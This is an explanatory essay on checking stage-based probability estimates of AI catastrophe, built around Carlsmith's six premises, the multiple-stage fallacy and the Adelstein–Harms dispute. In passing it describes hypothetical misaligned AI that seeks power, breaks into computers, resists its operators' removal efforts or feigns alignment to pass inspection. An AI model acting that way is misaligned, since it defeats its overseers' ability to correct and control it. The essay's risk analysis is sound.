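# Consistency checks for stage-based estimates of AI risk

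## What a stage-based estimate is and why it needs checking

A stage-based estimate is a probability for an outcome, found by listing the steps, or stages, that lead to it, giving each one a probability and multiplying. Companies estimate sales this way, starting with the number of people who see an advertisement and multiplying by the fraction who click on it, the fraction of those who fill a basket and the fraction of those who pay. People who study risks from artificial intelligence use the same method to estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, which is much harder because there are no past cases to count. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) split one such catastrophe into six stages and arrived at a probability of about 5% by 2070.

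A known weakness of the method is that its result can depend on how the estimator divided the question, as well as on what the estimator believes. Somebody who lists nine stages may get a much lower number than somebody who lists three, even if they agree about how the world works. Consistency checks can catch this by comparing the result with a second estimate of the same probability, made in a different way.

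### The chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B on the assumption that A has happened. By definition it equals the probability of both events divided by the probability of A:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives a rule for two events, and the lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course on probability derives it the same way:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

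To add a third event, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the rule again. P(A and B and C) equals P(A and B) × P(C given A and B), and replacing P(A and B) with the line above yields the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The pattern continues for any number of events. Each new factor is conditional on everything before it.

A commuter takes a bus, then a train, then a quick walk to be at her desk by nine. Over 100 mornings, the bus is on time on 80. She catches her train on 72 of those 80 (90%) and is at her desk by nine on 54 of those 72 (75%). The chain rule gives 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.54, which matches the direct count of 54 mornings out of 100.

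The bus is late on the other 20 mornings. She still catches the train on 4 of them, and on 3 of those 4 she is at her desk by nine. She is never on time without the train. So over all 100 mornings she catches the train on 76 and is on time on 57. These figures give marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each stage with nothing assumed about the others. Multiplying the marginal probabilities gives 0.80 × 0.76 × 0.57, or about 35%, far below the 54% of mornings on which all three things happen. The result is too low because the stages tend to happen together. She usually catches the train when the bus is on time, for example, and the marginal probabilities leave that out. The two multiplications would give the same result if the stages were independent of one another.

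When a stage-based estimate is wrong, either people put in the wrong numbers or the outcome could happen without some of the stages. The multiplication is valid because the chain rule is a theorem.

### Six premises about AI

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report is about the existential catastrophe that would follow if people lost control of AI systems that seek power. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith calls his stages premises, and two of his terms need explaining first.

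An "APS system" is advanced, planning and strategically aware. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using models of the world. Those models are reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

"PS" stands for power-seeking. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, but its objectives may be fine. A program running an electrical grid that sends power to only one of two towns during storms, because of a flaw in its objectives, is misaligned and perhaps harmful, but it does not threaten the whole future. If the same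 program broke into other computers to get more processing power, or resisted its operators' efforts to remove it, that would be misaligned power-seeking. A system is "fully PS-aligned" if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, and "practically PS-aligned" if it does not do so on the inputs it will actually receive. Carlsmith's third premise uses the second standard, which is much easier to meet.

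| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given all earlier premises | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build practically PS-aligned APS systems than to build ones that would seek power once deployed but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
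| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%; he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

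The six numbers rest on different amounts of argument. The 65% on premise 1 comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. The 20% he withholds from premise 2 is mostly for the possibility that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be that useful, perhaps because collections of narrow, specialised systems do the work. On premise 3, he finds the practical standard hard to think about. A system that pretends to be better aligned than it is could pass inspection, but he regards this as a fairly specific behaviour and expects ordinary testing to expose many other problems before deployment. Premise 4 requires that people responded badly to earlier, smaller failures, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar ones (about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina). He gives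 premise 5 only 40% because damage on that scale is still far from the disempowerment of everybody. He says he has not thought about premise 6 very much.

He describes all of these probabilities as unstable and says he offers them mainly to make disagreement productive. Stages serve that purpose better than a single number would. A reader who assigns 80% to premise 3 and accepts the other probabilities can see that the total doubles to about 10%. Two people whose totals are far apart can find the premise they disagree on.

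### How the worry arose

Suspicion of multiplied stages comes from American electoral politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance, at best, of getting through each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver's figure was 2%. Trump won the nomination. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, also reports the 2% and adds that Silver still gave Trump only a 12 or 13% chance in early January 2016.

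Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named the problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which he first posted on Facebook before the race was over. Trump had by then passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, put his chance of the nomination at 74%. Silver's numbers for the two remaining stages implied a chance of 50% × 50% = 25%.

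Trump's victory alone is weak evidence against the 2%, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Arbital's entry grants that a low starting probability may have been reasonable. The 25% is a more useful test, because it applies to a world in which Trump had already come through four rounds, and people living in that world disagreed with it by a wide margin. The comparison is imperfect, though, because traders in March also knew how Trump had got through those rounds and what had become of his rivals. In his own post-mortem, as Morris summarises it, Silver mainly blamed his team's lack of a formal statistical model and its presentation of "subjective odds" as percentages. They had no model because the present nomination process dates only from 1972 and the data are patchy. Silver's explanation is compatible with Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky's diagnosis concerns subjective odds of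 this kind.

Yudkowsky defines the multiple-stage fallacy as listing many stages leading to an outcome and multiplying their probabilities to get a small number for an event that may not be unlikely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three-part diagnosis in full and answers each part.

The main part of the problem is a failure to condition. People give a later stage the probability it seems to have today, instead of the probability it would have if every earlier stage had already happened. Yudkowsky guesses that Silver was picturing the Trump of summer 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. The same mistake lowers the commuter's estimate from 54% to 35%. Knowing the rule may not prevent the mistake, because people seem to change their minds less over a surprise they imagine than over one they witness.

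Another part is the neglect of alternative paths. An outcome may not need every stage on the list, in which case the product covers only some of the ways it can happen. The commuter is at her desk on time on 57 mornings, including 3 when the bus was late. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much for Silver, but Arbital's entry does give an example from Silver's case. Trump collected so many delegates that the convention fight in the supposed sixth stage never took place.

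The remaining part is people's reluctance to give probabilities near 0% or 100%, which means that a long enough list of stages will push the product of almost anything towards zero. A seventh stage at 50% would have taken Silver's forecast below 1%. Matching the market in March would have required about 90% and 80% for the last two stages, and Yudkowsky points out that those figures would have sounded very overconfident without a market to back them. He adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. He concludes that nobody should reason this way, and says he never has.

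Yudkowsky had held up an earlier post of Kaufman's as an "egregious" example. In that post, Kaufman had multiplied the probabilities of many stages to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages, and that he saw only one realistic path to revival, so he had neglected no serious alternatives. He conceded the point about imagined surprises, calling it "a real downside to this kind of modeling", but still thought the method was good in general. He argued that someone guessing at a large, uncertain quantity has little to go on, and that working through the steps reveals difficulties a guess would miss. He cited the sales estimates mentioned at the start, where in his experience splitting the process into steps works much better than guessing the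 overall rate. He added that two alleged failures, Silver's and his own, are too few to settle whether the method helps or hurts.

That seems right, though his favourable example is an easy one, because a company that estimates sales can measure each step on thousands of customers and correct itself next month. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has no such data. A more relevant example comes from someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgement Project, a research programme on forecasting. This person's recollection, quoted in the comments under the repost of Yudkowsky's essay, was that the top forecasters there used the technique all the time. But this is one person's memory, and it concerns questions that resolved soon enough for people to learn from their mistakes.

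### Carlsmith's version of the worry, and his reply

Carlsmith cites both sides of this exchange, which is why he lists nearly the same three worries about his own estimate. First, people may struggle to imagine adequately what they would believe if the earlier premises were true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Second, the final estimate may depend too much on the number of premises, for instance because people generally hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Third, the conclusion might be true even if some of the premises are false.

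He accepts the last of these. Power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe before 2070 even if not all six premises hold, so his product is a lower bound, and he would raise it by perhaps a percentage point or two to account for this. He tried to address the other two by rewording the argument with fewer premises and in positive terms, but he grants that the biases may remain.

Carlsmith also replies more generally that compressing an argument into very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, "risks hiding conjunctiveness, too", meaning the extent to which an outcome needs many things to be true together. If asked whether she will be at her desk by nine, the commuter may say 80%, having thought about the bus but forgotten the train. In a footnote, Carlsmith adds that a possible bias in one method of estimation does not show that another method is better, and that some things really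 do require many conditions.

This reply limits what the fallacy charge can establish. Yudkowsky describes ways in which a product of stage probabilities can come out too low, but he does not show that direct judgments of the same questions are more accurate, and one badly wrong forecast of a nomination could not show that. The reply also does not show that the 5% estimate avoided the errors he lists. A general defense of decomposition doesn't establish that these six numbers are accurate, so each one has to be examined.

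### What a consistency check can show

An estimator can check today whether a set of probabilities is coherent, that is, whether they follow the rules of probability. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens by 2070 would test the forecast too late to be useful, and would provide only a single case.

Kaufman gives an example of incoherence. Suppose someone assigns a 50% chance each to "we go to war", "we go to war with Russia" and "we go to war with China". The chance of at least one of the two wars is the sum of their chances minus the chance of both. This equals 50% only if the chance of both is also 50%, which means that neither war happens without the other. Someone who thinks the two wars are unrelated should put the chance of both at 25% and the chance of at least one at 75%. So unless this person believes that neither war can happen without the other, at least one of the three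 numbers is wrong, though we can't tell which from the arithmetic alone.

A failed check therefore shows that at least one of the two estimates is wrong, provided both are for the same outcome, by the same date, on the same evidence. The commuter's 54% and 57% do not contradict each other, because the first is the chance that the bus is punctual and the commuter arrives on time, and the second is the chance that the commuter arrives on time whether or not the bus is punctual. Similarly, someone could accept Carlsmith's product of about 5% and still put the total risk from power-seeking AI at 7%, if the extra two percentage points come from scenarios outside his premises.

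A passed check proves much less, because coherent estimates can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who announces a 10% chance of rain and a 90% chance of dry weather every morning, in a city where it rains every other day, is coherent but badly wrong. When Carlsmith put low-end and high-end estimates into his six premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Both results satisfy the chain rule, but they cannot both be accurate. Agreement between two answers also counts for less when the same person produces both and knows the first while working out the second, since they can easily adjust one number to match the other.

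Within those limits, an estimator can run four checks on a stage-based estimate:

- Ask for each stage's probability with the earlier stages stated as established facts, and compare it with the marginal probability of the same stage.
- Build the estimate once in a conjunctive version, where the outcome requires all of the listed stages, and once in a disjunctive version, where any one of several complete routes is enough, and see whether the totals match.
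- Change the granularity, which is how finely the estimate divides the path to the outcome, by merging or splitting stages, and see whether the product stays put.
- Compare the product with a holistic estimate, a direct judgment of the whole outcome's probability made without multiplying anything.

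## Asking for conditional rather than marginal probabilities

The chain rule multiplies the probability of each stage given that all the earlier stages have happened, so the question for stage 4 is "How likely is stage 4 if stages 1 to 3 have happened?" rather than "How likely is stage 4?" Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4, a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI systems, assumes that the first three premises hold. Someone asked only how likely such damage is by 2070 might say 15%, because she is allowing for worlds in which nobody builds the systems. She may agree with Carlsmith entirely, since his probabilities for the first four premises multiply to 13.5%. But if she replaces his 65% with her 15%, the total drops from 5.1% to 1.2%, because she has counted her doubts about the first three stages twice.

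That mistake is fairly easy to notice, because systems that nobody built can't do any damage. It is harder to notice when an earlier stage matters only as evidence. Suppose a large jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely. Any single draw has a one in three chance of being blue. Multiplying a hundred of these chances together gives about 2 in 10^48 as the chance of drawing a hundred blue beans. The right answer is one in three, because once one bean is blue, the other ninety-nine are certain to be blue. The first bean doesn't make the others blue, but it shows which jar this is. The stages of a forecast can depend on one another in the same way, through some fact about the world that affects all of them.

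### A worked example with two models of the world

Most forecasts fall somewhere between the jar and a set of independent coin flips. In a hypothetical example, an estimator has two models of how the world works and thinks them equally likely. Each of four stages has a probability of 0.9 under the high model and 0.3 under the low model, and the stages are independent within each model.

The marginal probability of every stage is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6. Multiplying four of these gives 0.13.

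To get the conditional probabilities, imagine 20,000 possible worlds, 10,000 for each model, and remove the worlds in which a stage fails to happen.

| | High-model worlds left | Low-model worlds left | All worlds left | Conditional probability of the stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | |
| After stage 1 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 / 20,000 = 0.60 |
| After stage 2 | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 | 9,000 / 12,000 = 0.75 |
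| After stage 3 | 7,290 | 270 | 7,560 | 7,560 / 9,000 = 0.84 |
| After stage 4 | 6,561 | 81 | 6,642 | 6,642 / 7,560 = 0.88 |

All four stages happen in 6,642 of the 20,000 worlds, or 33%. That is more than two and a half times the probability calculated from the marginals.

The conditional probabilities rise because each success is evidence for the high model. Stage 1 eliminates 7,000 low-model worlds and only 1,000 high-model ones, so 9,000 of the 12,000 survivors, or 75%, are high-model worlds. The probability of stage 2 is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. After stage 2, the high model has a probability of 90%, so the probability of stage 3 is 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.84. After stage 3, the high model's probability is about 96%, and the same calculation gives 0.88 for stage 4. A success is three times as likely under the high model as under the low one, so each success triples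 the odds on the high model, from 1:1 at the start to 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the models are. If each stage's probability had been 0.65 under one model and 0.55 under the other, the marginals would still have been 0.6 and their product 13%, but the correct joint probability would have been 13.5%. Using marginals therefore introduces almost no error when an estimator's models nearly agree about every stage. But people's models of AI risk differ a great deal, and a careful estimator usually gives some weight to more than one.

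### Why the words "given the earlier stages" are not enough

An estimator who understands all this and writes "given stages 1 to 3" in front of the question can still give a number that is too low. Suppose that in the two-model example she moves only halfway from each marginal probability to the correct conditional one. Her four numbers are then 0.60, 0.675, 0.72 and 0.74, and their product is 22%, a third lower than the correct answer.

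One reason people might stop halfway is that many of their stage judgments come from the same few general beliefs. Suppose someone thinks that technology changes gradually. She doubts Carlsmith's premise 3, that practically aligned systems are much harder to build, partly because she expects engineers to meet problems one at a time and fix them. She doubts premise 5, that the damage grows into the disempowerment of nearly everyone, because she doesn't expect any AI system to leap ahead of the people trying to stop it. When she gets to premise 5, she has to assume that premise 3 turned out true. She should then lower her confidence in gradual change, since that belief led her to expect the opposite, but she may instead accept premise 3 as an isolated fact and leave her other beliefs unchanged. Judgments about premises 2 and 4 may likewise both depend on a belief about how well companies and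 governments resist incentives that lead them to harm others.

Revising a general belief is harder than granting a fact, especially when the next task is to make another prediction with that belief.

Many of the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for his premises. When these are converted to log-odds, most pairs of premises are positively correlated across reviewers. A reviewer who rates one premise as likely tends to rate the others as likely too, which is what one would expect if a single world view drove all of a person's answers. But this deserves almost no weight as evidence, because there were few reviewers, the correlations are not independent of one another, and at least one reviewer used different stages, which somebody had to fit to Carlsmith's six.

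Even with more data, the correlations would not show that reviewers updated too little, because they would also appear if every reviewer had conditioned perfectly. Suppose two people use the two-model example, but one starts by giving the high model 80% and the other 20%. If both update correctly, the first gives the four stages 78%, 85%, 88% and 89%, while the second gives them 42%, 56%, 72% and 82%. The first person's estimates are higher at every stage, though neither person has made a mistake. The correlations therefore suggest only that reviewers have different general outlooks, which is unsurprising. A more telling sign would be whether disagreements shrink at later stages. In this example the gap falls from 36 percentage points to 7, because conditioning on three successes moves both people towards the same model.

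People can also under-update by overlooking what the early stages would show about other forecasters. Somebody who estimates the risk from AI is often responding to others who think it is high. If she thought stages 1 to 3 were unlikely and they happen, the people who expected them have been right three times in a row. She should then trust those people more about stage 4, even if she never understood their reasons. Similarly, a gambler who has lost three bets to the same opponent on unrelated subjects should hesitate before taking a fourth, even though he has learned nothing about the new subject. The forecaster will find this update hard to make when she only imagines the early stages, because her own picture of stage 4 has not changed. The update applies only if the early stages would have surprised her and the people who predicted them also predict stage 4. Someone who had given each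 of the first three stages 95% would learn little from seeing them happen.

Kaufman's cryonics estimate shows how well an attentive person can estimate conditional probabilities. He listed things that could go wrong, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* gives the example of society collapsing and his cryonics organisation going out of business. The two are clearly correlated, so he meant the second probability to cover only the worlds in which society survives. He also gave a fairly low probability to a simulation of his brain being too expensive, because by the time anyone could scan and simulate a brain, very cheap and powerful computers would probably exist. He worked out what else would be true in a world that had reached that stage and adjusted his number to match.

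Kaufman describes the bankruptcy figure as the chance that society won't collapse but the organisation goes out of business anyway. Read literally, that is the joint probability of two events. If society has a 50% chance of surviving and the organisation would fail in 20% of the worlds where it does, the joint probability is 10% and the conditional probability is 20%. Kaufman says elsewhere in the same passage that his guesses are conditional, so he presumably used the right one, but someone answering a question worded like his description could easily give the wrong number. He conceded to Yudkowsky that it is hard to fully absorb a surprise one has only imagined, and he takes this as a reason to put less trust in predictions made this way.

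### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

A recent dispute about AI risk centered on whether the probabilities were actually conditional. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. Adelstein listed five things that could prevent this and gave each a probability, assuming the previous ones had failed.

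| What might prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe by default | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| People notice a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

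The numbers in the right-hand column multiply to 2.6%. Adelstein knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, writing, "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." He argued that Silver's chain was different because a candidate who gets through three rounds will very probably get through the rest, whereas misaligned AI that nobody catches in time still might not kill everyone.

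Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that Adelstein avoided the most obvious errors. But he argues that Adelstein told himself he was conditioning and then used reasons that the conditions had already ruled out.

The third row is the clearest case. In the second row, Adelstein relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer. His reasons for optimism in the third row include directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. But the third row applies only if the second has failed, which means that RLHF did not work. Harms suggests combining the two rows, which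 would give a 91% chance of success (100% minus 30% × 30%). Anyone who finds 91% too confident for "some alignment method works in time, and the developers use it" has to lower at least one of the 70% figures.

The fifth row has a similar problem. Adelstein gives humanity a 20% chance there partly because an AI might need to run many experiments that it couldn't hide. Harms answers that, by this point, people have already failed to notice the danger or to act on it, so visible experiments may not be much of an obstacle. Adelstein's other reason, that there may be no cheap technology able to kill everyone, doesn't depend on the earlier rows, so Harms's answer doesn't affect it.

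Removing the fifth row's protection altogether would raise the estimate only from 2.6% to 3.2%, while lowering the third row from 70% to 40% would double it to 5.2%. The third row therefore matters more, and Harms's objection to it is partly right. Some of Adelstein's reasons repeat the second row. Others, such as using AI systems to help with alignment research or building lie detectors for them, could still apply after ordinary training had failed. Adelstein could defend a high number, but he would have to base it on those reasons alone.

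A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that Adelstein had used "RLHF" as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. Harms agreed that he should have considered this and said that much of his criticism of RLHF might fail as a result, though another commenter thought this reading didn't fit the text consistently. The shorthand reading makes Adelstein's 70% on the second row easier to defend, because the estimate then applies to the best current methods rather than to one ageing technique. But it makes his estimate on the third row harder to defend, because the failure of every current method would eliminate more of the reasons he gives for it.

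Harms is less convincing on the fourth row. He lists five things that have to go right for a near miss to save humanity: the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to band together, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. He then uses Adelstein's own point against him, that five steps at 80% each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. This is partly a joke, but it uses the method he is criticising. A world that has noticed a frightening AI is more likely to band together, and one that has fought and beaten it is more likely to ban the technology. A better reason to doubt the 60% is that the earlier failures are evidence about the people involved. If developers released dangerous systems despite years of alignment research, they may have faced fierce competition and taken little care, and those conditions would also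 make a worldwide shutdown harder.

Harms also objects to Adelstein's remark that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves a lot of uncertainty. He imagines someone who divides humanity's survival over the next hundred years into a hundred yearly stages. Knowing nothing in particular about 2093, this person guesses that the chance of surviving that year is 99%. A hundred such guesses multiply to 37%, which implies a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone. Here the same failure to condition on earlier stages makes the risk estimate too high. A civilisation that had already lived with superintelligent AI for decades would have excellent evidence that the AI was safe, so its chance of surviving one more year should be well over 99%. Estimating each stage without conditioning makes any outcome described as a long series of hurdles seem too unlikely.

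The host of the podcast Doom Debates had already pressed Adelstein on the same point in the episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*, released on 10 February 2026. He commented under Harms's post that he had warned Adelstein about the multiple-stage fallacy but had not been able to pin down what was wrong with the stages. Pointing to a particular reason that a particular earlier stage has ruled out gives an estimate's author more to respond to than calling the estimate a multiple-stage fallacy.

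### Carlsmith's premises without the conditions

Philosophers sometimes state Carlsmith's argument without its conditions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the six premises from a 2025 version of the argument and notes that he treats them as unconditional claims. He doesn't explain this change, but it is harmless for his purpose because he doesn't assign probabilities to the premises or multiply them. He wants to know whether there are good arguments for certain premises, and a plain list of claims is easier to work with. The deductive argument works equally well in either form, since "A, and if A then B" and "A, and B" both imply B.

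The change matters to a reader who wants to assign probabilities to the premises and multiply them, because the premises are not independent. The Disempowerment and Catastrophe premises refer to events in earlier premises, so their unconditional probabilities already account for the chance that those events never happen.

Asking for conditional probabilities also changes which objections are relevant. A reason to think that nobody will build powerful AI agents by 2070 casts doubt on the unconditional claim that some of them will seek power in high-impact ways, but it doesn't justify lowering Carlsmith's conditional estimate of 65%, which applies only to worlds where such agents are feasible.

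Thorstad questions whether intelligent agents with a wide range of goals would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, rather than just find power useful. One of his arguments is that language models already show a good understanding of morality, which makes them less likely to pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm. He directs this at the reasoning behind both the premise about the difficulty of alignment and the premise about power-seeking. Suppose a reader finds it persuasive and halves her probability for both. With Carlsmith's other numbers, the first change reduces the total from 5.1% to 2.6%, and the second reduces it to 1.3%. The first change may be fair, but the second needs a separate justification, because the power-seeking premise assumes a world in which alignment turned out to be much harder, and in that world moral understanding in language models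 has evidently not been enough. Thorstad doesn't make this mistake, since he never multiplies the probabilities, but his version of the premises includes no warning against it.

### How to ask for a conditional probability

A few habits make it more likely that an estimator's answer is really conditional. They have the estimator write out how the condition changes their view before giving a number.

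The first habit is to describe, in concrete detail, a world in which the earlier stages have happened. For Carlsmith's premise 5, an estimator might write that several companies sell AI systems that plan and act on their own, and that inspectors approved some that later worked against their owners. In this world, smaller incidents came first, the fixes failed, and the damage has now passed a trillion dollars.

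She then writes down what she would have learned from living through this. Some lessons raise the probability of total disempowerment. Inspection doesn't find these problems reliably, developers have more than once let commercial pressure override caution, and developers who failed to prevent the last three failures are less likely to prevent the next. Other lessons lower the probability. Governments have more reason to act after a trillion dollars of damage, and the systems caused that damage openly enough for people to measure it, so perhaps they were not capable of much more. Conditioning on a disaster therefore doesn't always make a worse one more likely, which an estimator who simply decided to "update upwards" would miss.

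Adelstein's third row suggests another precaution. Before giving each probability, the estimator should list the reasons for it and cross out any already refuted at an earlier stage.

It helps to ask for counts, such as "Of 100 worlds like this one, in how many does the damage go on to disempower nearly everybody?" *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports that people reason better with counts of this kind, which are called natural frequencies. Judging a hypothesis against data means comparing two groups of cases that both contain the data, those where the hypothesis is true and those where it is false. Counts make it easier to leave out the cases that lack the data, as we did with the eliminated worlds in the two-model table. The benefit may be smaller for AI forecasts. In a textbook problem, the experimenter supplies the numbers and the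 participant only has to combine them. Nobody can supply counts of worlds with power-seeking AI, so a forecaster has to estimate them herself, and using counts only helps her keep track of which worlds she is considering.

After giving the conditional probability of a stage, the estimator should also give its marginal probability and explain the difference. For premise 5 most of the difference is trivial, because power-seeking can't grow into disempowerment if it never started. Premise 3 is more revealing, because even without assuming that anyone can build the systems by 2070, she can judge whether practical alignment would be much harder. If her answer is the same either way, she is claiming that learning the systems could be built by then wouldn't change her view of how hard alignment is. That could be right, but many people would say that early arrival leaves less time for safety research.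 If she can't explain a difference, or finds none where she expected one, she has reason to go back to the description.

### Reversing the order of two stages

The probability that two stages both happen doesn't depend on which of them the estimator considers first. The chain rule can therefore run in either direction:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

For the commuter's bus and train, the first product is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. She catches the train on 76 of 100 mornings, and the bus was on time on 72 of those 76, or about 95%, so the second product is 0.76 × 72/76 = 0.72. An estimator who gives all four probabilities separately can compare the two products. If they differ, at least one of the probabilities is wrong.

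An estimator can check Carlsmith's premises 3 and 4 by reversing their order, assuming throughout that the first two premises hold. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that alignment is much harder and a 65% chance of trillion-dollar damage if it is, which multiply to 26%. In the reverse order, the estimator first asks how likely the damage is without assuming anything about the difficulty of alignment, then how likely it is that alignment was much harder, given that the damage happened. Suppose she answers the second question with 90%, because such damage would be strong evidence of difficulty. To agree with Carlsmith's 26%, her answer to the first must be about 29%. If she also accepts his 40%, she must think the damage has only about a 5% chance of happening when alignment is not much harder.

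If she answers 40% to the first question, the reversed product is 36% instead of 26%. With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, the overall estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.1%. She might decide that she had updated too little when judging premise 4, that she had been too confident that the damage would imply difficulty, or that 40% was too high.

People can fail this test badly. In an experiment in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (2017), participants read a story about stolen jewellery and at first gave an average probability of 1.5% that a character called Chad had taken it. After they read a further claim about Chad, the average rose to 34%. On average, they gave the claim a 40% chance of being true, or 79% if Chad was guilty. Multiplying 1.5% by 79% should give the same result as multiplying 40% by 34%, because each product is the probability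 that Chad is guilty and the claim is true, but the first is about 1.2% and the second is 13.6%.

The researchers tested an equivalent form of the rule: learning of the claim should raise the probability of guilt by the same factor as learning of guilt raises the probability of the claim. Participants' answers broke this rule, and still did after the researchers excluded 23 people who had done poorly on easy questions about the story (p = .006, with 16 people in each of the two groups compared).

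These participants changed their minds too much. Starting from 1.5%, the other averages would justify a rise to about 3%. This counts against correcting every conditional estimate upwards by a standard amount, because people's errors can go in either direction. It doesn't refute the idea that people under-update on imagined stages, since participants had actually read the new claim and the experiment deliberately began with a suspect whom hardly anyone suspected.

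*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that people's estimates of simple probabilities agree with probability theory once the random noise in their answers cancels out. But its model covers only unconditional probabilities, and the paper warns that the result doesn't show that people follow Bayes' theorem when judging conditional ones. An estimator therefore can't assume that averaging several people's conditional answers will remove the error, as it might if noise were the only problem.

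The reversal test also fails to catch someone who ignores the conditions completely. In the two-model example, this person gives 0.6 for stage 1, for stage 2, and for each stage given the other. Both products are 0.36, so she passes the test, but the correct answer is 0.45. Her four numbers are coherent, but they imply that the stages are independent. To find the mistake, she has to notice that her conditional and marginal probabilities for stage 2 are equal, and ask whether she believes that learning stage 1 had happened would tell her nothing about stage 2.

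## Building the estimate as a chain and as a set of routes

Reversing two stages tests the probabilities that an estimator has already written down, but not whether the catastrophe could happen without all of her stages. To check for other routes, she can rebuild the estimate as a disjunctive model, where any one of several routes is enough for the outcome. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Carlsmith's six premises as an example of a conjunctive model and Nate Soares's account of AI risk as an example of a disjunctive one. It treats both as simplifications, since a real disaster might need A and B together, or C alone.

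Each form puts an easily checked limit on the estimate. A chain of requirements can't be more probable than its least probable stage, and a set of routes can't be less probable than its most probable route.

People use the word "disjunctive" for two different rewrites of a stage-based estimate. The first keeps the same stages but describes each one as something that might go right, so that success at any one stage prevents the catastrophe. The second lists different routes to the catastrophe, and only this one can show that the original chain was incomplete.

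### Rewording the stages as ways to be safe

In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his argument as a list of six things that might prevent a catastrophe, rather than six things that must happen for one to occur. He gives each a probability, assuming that nothing earlier on the list has prevented the catastrophe.

| What might prevent the catastrophe by 2070 | Probability, if nothing earlier has | Share of all possible worlds |
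| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems are not both possible and affordable | 35% | 35.0% |
| 2. There are no strong incentives to build them | 20% | 13.0% |
| 3. Practically aligned systems are not much harder to build | 60% | 31.2% |
| 4. The systems never seek power in ways that do $1 trillion of damage | 35% | 7.3% |
| 5. The power-seeking does not grow to disempower nearly everyone | 60% | 8.1% |
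| 6. The disempowerment is not an existential catastrophe | 5% | 0.3% |

The shares in the right-hand column, calculated from Carlsmith's probabilities, add up to 94.9%. He reports about 95%, which is consistent with the 5% from his original chain. The two had to agree, because each probability in the middle column is 100% minus the one he gave the matching premise. They would have agreed even if all six of his original numbers had been far too low.

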